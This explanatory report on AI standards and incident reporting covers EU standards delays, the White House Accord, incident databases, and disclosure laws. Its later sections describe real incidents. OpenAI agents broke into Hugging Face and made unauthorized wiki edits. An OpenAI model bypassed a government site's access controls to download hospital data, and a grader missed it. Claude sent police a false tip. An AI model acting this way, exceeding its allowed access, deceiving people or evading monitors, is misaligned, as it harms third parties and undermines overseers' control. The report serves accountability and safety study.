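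This review is useful only once there are standards to review, and CEN and CENELEC, the two organizations responsible for them, missed their original deadline of April 2025. They released the first of the main standards, on quality management, for formal comment that October, and said they aimed to have the key ones ready by the end of 2026. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which Colorado had been willing to accept, because it deals largely with risks to the organization that uses AI, while the EU's act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

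The missing standards delayed the law itself. The Commission cited them as a main reason when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems in November 2025. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

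In Europe, the legal reference to standards has so far delayed requirements from taking effect, because companies and regulators were waiting for a text that the standards organizations had not finished. People who worry about lock-in expect a different problem, which is that a legal reference will keep a weak method in force for too long. The Commission can get around the delay by writing its own specifications if suitable standards don't arrive. For the most capable general-purpose models, it has relied on the Code of Practice in the meantime.

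### The White House Accord

The US government has asked the largest AI companies to set standards for themselves. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles", and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

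The companies later agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

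The companies appear to write both the accord's principles and the standards that follow from them. According to Scribner and colleagues, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that company leaders had drafted the list of principles. The January standards are "internal", and the published commitments name no outside body to write or approve them, so there could be six different minimums. An auditor who checked a company against its own standard could report full compliance even if the standard required very little. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

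The accord doesn't specify who may carry out the audits either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then certifies them. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and reports that state what the auditor left out. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar case. The gap is real even though both auditors work for firms that would gain from rules excluding less qualified competitors.

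Financial auditing shows how a profession can lose the power to write its own standards. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Until 2002, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards for public companies. That year, Congress gave the job to a new oversight board and barred auditors from providing certain other services to their audit clients, such as designing financial information systems.

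### Should companies write the standards?

The best argument for having companies write the best practices is that they know things others don't. Only a handful of developers have trained a frontier model, and their staff see new failures months before outsiders do. An outside author would have to ask them for most of the facts. Companies are also more likely to use a control that their own engineers designed, since it will fit the way they work.

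Companies can also write standards faster. NIST has spent more than sixteen months on a politically ordered revision without publishing a draft, and Europe's standards are well over a year late. Desai describes a private scheme that combines an established security audit with a new certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. The Trump administration generally prefers this private approach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

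Critics doubt that companies will write standards that constrain them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Four of the six signatories had already weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, mostly citing competition. A shared minimum could in theory solve that problem, because no company would fall behind by obeying a rule that also bound its rivals. But six separate internal standards would still leave each company with a reason to set its own minimum low. Trump hopes the companies will be "policing each other", which they can do only if they can see what the others do.

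Companies can also use a shared standard to keep competitors out. The National Electrical Code, which a private association writes and many US states and cities adopt as law, once approved only metal conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Before a 1980 vote on allowing plastic conduit, steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that this kind of vote-packing was not immune from antitrust law, but by then the makers of plastic conduit had lost years of sales.

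That case is an example of deliberate lock-in through a repository. The steel companies knew that governments would probably adopt the association's decision with little further thought. Large AI developers could do something similar without packing a meeting, by writing a standard that only a company with hundreds of safety staff can satisfy. Desai makes the related point that audits could become too expensive for small developers.

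An outside check could keep most of the benefit of companies' knowledge without letting them decide alone. Companies could write the first draft, as they do in much of European standard-setting, and an outside body could check whether the text is strict enough, publish its objections and set a date for review. This would take longer than the four months between the accord and its January deadline.

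Who wrote the standards will matter more if they acquire legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation. Even without regulation, a person harmed by a signatory's model could cite the company's own standard as evidence of what reasonable care required, and the company could cite the same standard as evidence that it had been careful. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still find that all six companies had set their minimums too low, unless Congress or a state had already given them a safe harbor for following those standards.

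## Do incident databases change what developers do?

Incident databases could supply evidence that a recommended practice had failed. If several companies ran the same test from a repository and then released models with the fault it was supposed to catch, the repository's curator would have a good reason to remove the test or add a warning. NIST has not yet cited such evidence as a reason for revising its AI guidance.

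Others can learn from an incident only if the record includes what the developer or user did beforehand. The Sullivan & Cromwell entry notes that the firm's staff had not followed its AI policies, so another law firm can learn that it needs to enforce its rules as well as write them.

### How two databases decide what counts

The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system may have played a part. The OECD's monitor covers events in which an AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly, and has a separate category, "hazards", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two work.

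| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Where reports come from | Volunteers' submissions, mostly news articles | An automated news feed |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| How reports are merged | Editors attach them to an existing incident | Software groups articles that appear within four days of each other |
| Entries by mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

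Reporters often return to an event months later, when someone sues or a regulator acts, and their later articles can become a new entry because of the four-day window. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry from July 31, covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), from September 6, covers the same attack along with a newer story, so anyone adding up the entries would count the attack twice.

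More than a third of the monitor's 14,530 entries are hazards. One of them, OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), records a research finding that had harmed nobody. Tracking such findings is reasonable, but it means the total is not a count of harms.

The monitor's software also labels each entry by type of harm, severity, place and the groups affected. The AI Incident Database instead lets researchers add their own classification schemes. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones. Another covers technical causes and marks each as known or possible. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, researchers had applied the first scheme to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the second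 to 188, which left about three-quarters without a classified cause.

### Why a rising count doesn't show rising harm

The AI Incident Database has nearly doubled in size since 2024. This could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists and volunteers report more of what goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues used US figures to try to separate these explanations for one kind of harm, conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it.

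| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Separate cases, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

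The number of entries rose almost tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds. The estimated risk per conversation fell, but more people were probably harmed in total. These estimates are rough because they rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers applied to other companies' chatbots. Their model gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell, and 32% to the possibility that the data could not settle the question.

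The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A language model's estimate of how many cases of harm these incidents covered rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

Databases also miss many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event has to pass: someone detects the harm, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and then the database picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. To use invented percentages, suppose that 1,000 dramatic failures each have a 90% chance of passing each stage, and 1,000 quiet ones, such as unfair credit decisions, each have a 50% chance. The database would contain about 531 of the dramatic failures and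 16 of the quiet ones. A developer who set priorities by counting entries could therefore neglect a common harm.

### Ambiguous cases and a common form

The database's editors have acknowledged that some cases are hard to record as discrete incidents. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some children ended up in foster care, and the government resigned. The editors could not establish exactly when the algorithm started and stopped causing harm, and they could have counted the scandal as one incident or as thousands.

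Chatbots raise a similar problem, because one fault can affect many users in nearly the same way. The editors proposed treating these repeats as "variants" of a known incident if the system, the cause and the type of harm match. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to link new reports to existing incidents.

In other cases nobody can identify the victims. In one entry, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Any harm was to public debate. The editors include such incidents but consider them among the hardest to compare with others.

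They also distinguish facts that are unavailable from facts that nobody can recover. A company may know which version of a model failed and choose not to publish it. But if nobody kept the logs, even a legal duty to report would not recover the information. It can also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that records from different countries can be compared. Countries can adapt the criteria to their own laws. The criteria are meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and understand how AI affects people. A common form could reduce some of the differences between databases, but records will still lack any facts that the people filling it in don't know.

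### From a record to a different practice

For a database to improve safety practice, people have to record incidents and find their causes, a curator has to change a recommended practice, and developers have to adopt the change. A developer could also learn directly from the records, without waiting for the curator.

The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), proposed that developers look up failures relevant to their own products and include them in their safety tests. It also proposed that engineers could send colleagues a link to an incident to convince them that a precaution was necessary.

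There is some progress on turning incident records into tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database of AI agent incidents that requires each record to explain how the failure happened. The database's creators use the records to develop test scenarios and to look for kinds of failure that existing tests miss. Developers would still have to run the tests and act on the results.

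Cases in which the whole process worked are much harder to find. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 on how incident databases affect developers found no framework, catalog entry or company policy that had changed because of a database record. One search of one archive could easily miss a case, and companies have little reason to announce that another company's failure made them change a policy. NIST's framework lists public incident reports among the evidence organizations can use, so some developers probably do consult them. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* describes uses for such reports only in research, regulation and teaching.

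Incidents are often collected without anyone working out what caused them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk, because this step is also needed. Researchers have tried using language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. But most public records come from news articles, and reporters seldom have access to a developer's test results or instructions to the model.

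### How OpenAI and Anthropic learned from their own failures

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems. Both companies then changed how they evaluate models, so these cases are a good test of whether shared databases contributed to those changes.

| Case | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
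|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | July | July | The next day, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before the public did | Early September |
| An OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | September | Mid-October |
| Anthropic's Claude sends police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a conventional security incident. It treated the wiki case, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming site, as another example of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's wishes), and had no comparable routine for disclosing it. The public found out only because outside researchers documented the edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared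 (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). According to Fortune (2026), two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports from the previous six months. A month later, its list had grown to 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

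In one of the cases OpenAI rated critical, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. A second AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the responses correct and did not consistently flag the behavior. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that graders which miss successful cheating reward it and make it more likely. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring, and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. OpenAI recorded this failure, identified at least part of the cause, and changed its practice without using a shared database.

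Anthropic's case was similar. The company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips, and the model submitted a false account of seeing someone nearby. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but had not forbidden filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

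Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs. Anthropic took 72 days to find it and another 11 to disclose it. It then turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

Anthropic had already disclosed a different problem on July 30. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. This classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because filling in a web form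 the model was allowed to visit isn't an escape attempt.

As far as the published accounts show, no shared database played a part in any of these changes. The companies learned from internal reviews and sometimes directly from other organizations. For example, according to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute told the company on August 3 that some models had gone beyond the scope of a test the institute had begun on July 25. Anthropic may have checked its own systems partly because of OpenAI's breach, but news coverage would have been enough to prompt that.

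Information mostly went from the companies to the databases. The OECD's entries on OpenAI's agents are based on news reports that appeared after the company had begun to investigate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, another curated list, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously.

The earliest case on OpenAI's list dates from January, six months before Claude sent the false tip. If OpenAI had recognized the problem then and warned other developers about testing agents on the live internet, Anthropic might have restricted its tests before July. But OpenAI often took months to notice its own cases, and developers can't report an incident to a database before they notice it.

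### What aviation and software have

Airlines had a similar problem in the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was designed to pass on warnings about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it, but NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares reports. Except in cases of accidents and crimes, the FAA doesn't use a report against the person who filed it, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days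 can usually avoid a fine or suspension. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts someone who can fix it. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can demand records and testimony.

AI incident databases can't promise that regulators will treat an engineer or company leniently for reporting a failure, and they can't demand a developer's logs, though the AI Incident Database does accept anonymous submissions. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The states had good reason, but a company that expects such demands may hesitate to volunteer its less serious failures, the ones that could warn others in time.

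*The Agent Incident Registry* notes NASA's warning that the voluntary reports in its aviation system can't be used to estimate a problem's total frequency or a stable trend. The system is still valuable because a single report can reveal a hazard, and an AI incident database could be useful in the same way.

The AI Incident Database is partly modeled on the CVE list, but the CVE list works differently. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that the researcher who found it, the software's maker and its customers can all refer to the same flaw. Other people can often reproduce the flaw. The maker then issues a fix, and scanning tools find the computers that still need it. The US government also sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies to act on some flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

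The US government has paid for the CVE program for decades, although the contract nearly lapsed in April 2025. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) contrasts the AI Incident Database, which was then only starting out, with this kind of long investment and the authority it brings. More money would help with investigations, but it wouldn't make AI failures as easy to repair as software flaws. Anthropic could rewrite the instruction that allowed Claude to submit forms, but the model might then take another action that nobody had thought to forbid.

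Researchers generally support incident reporting for AI, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that their proposals differ and sometimes conflict in their designs and goals. A system needs to name companies if it is meant to hold them responsible, but may need to protect them if it is meant to collect early warnings.

### Reports that the public may not see

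New laws will require some companies to report incidents. In the EU, providers and deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the AI Office. The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting requirement for those systems will probably produce few reports before then.

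The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, The Next Web reports. The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If the false tip had counted as serious harm, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, because it disclosed the tip 11 days after finding it. The 72 days before Anthropic found the tip would not have counted, so a company with poor monitoring can take longer to report an incident than one that monitors carefully.

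The tip probably wouldn't have counted anyway. The Next Web notes that the wiki case doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories either, because it caused no clear security breach or measurable harm.

California's narrower law requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although some kinds of deception by a model can count without causing either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also covers only a few developers and very serious events. They found that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reporting.

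These duties have already affected company documents. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 includes sections on detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. The company's agents began editing the German wiki the same month, and the public did not hear about it until September.

Most of the records will not be public. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish an annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information. The summary may show how many incidents occurred, but probably not which safety test a developer had relied on.

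The reports to the EU could contain the information that public databases lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the Code that asked companies for a "root cause analysis" and the chain of events behind an incident. With enough of these reports, the AI Office could learn whether several companies had relied on the same weak test. The OECD or NIST could act on that finding only if the office shared it.
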